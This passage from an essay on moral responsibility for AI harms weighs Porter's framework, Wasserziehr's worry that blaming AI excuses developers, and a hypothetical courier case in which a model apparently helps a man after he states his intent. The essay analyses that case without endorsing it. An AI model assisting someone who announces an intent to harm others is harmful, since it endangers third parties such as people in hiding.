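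The test is hardly needed for the man, who never lost control of his purpose, but it is more useful for the developers in both cases. Anthropic asks why anyone should keep developing models that can be misused for espionage on this scale, and answers that defenders need the same abilities to detect and disrupt such attacks. This is the right kind of answer to Porter's question, but how good it is depends on how much defenders gain and how often attackers get through. The organisations that bear the risk should have some say in weighing the two. A company that sells a chatbot for writing text messages would have to justify the risk to people in hiding by the chatbot's convenience for everyone else, which may be possible if the safeguards are effective and inexpensive.

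Porter allows that beings other than humans could bear responsibility. Today's systems don't qualify, but future ones might act out of real regard for others, and they would then share responsibility with the people who put them to work, as human delegates sometimes do. Porter's framework therefore needn't change much if we decide that a model can be callous. The model would become another responsible party, and the responsibility of the others would stay the same.

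### Does judging the model let its maker off?

Wasserziehr fears that blaming AI helps its makers dodge responsibility, and thinks some public figures have already begun to imply that AI is responsible for what it produces. A company's description of its own model can have a similar effect. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, criticises Anthropic's constitution for encouraging readers to think of Claude as if it had a human being's moral character, partly because such descriptions shape how people assign responsibility.

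Philosophers who separate the three kinds of responsibility can reply that judging the model need not excuse anyone else. If a school employs a cruel teacher, calling him cruel doesn't clear the school, and it makes the school's failure to check his references look worse. The developer has less of an excuse than the school, because an employer can sometimes blame an employee's character on his life before he was hired, while a model gets its character from the company that trained it.

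Calling an AI system a mere tool can also protect the company that developed it. The maker of a kitchen knife isn't usually to blame for a stabbing, and a developer may similarly say that the man misused its product. That is largely true in version B, but in version A it leaves out the most important fact, that he told the model what he was going to do. The company had advertised an assistant that could take such information into account, which a knife can't do.

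The reply depends on how people assign blame. Wasserziehr's worry is well founded when people have to divide a fixed amount of fault, as the mock jurors did. An inquiry into the courier case could avoid the problem by settling what the man, the developer and the regulator each owe before it considers the model. It could then ask whether the model was callous, to help decide whether anyone should go on using it.
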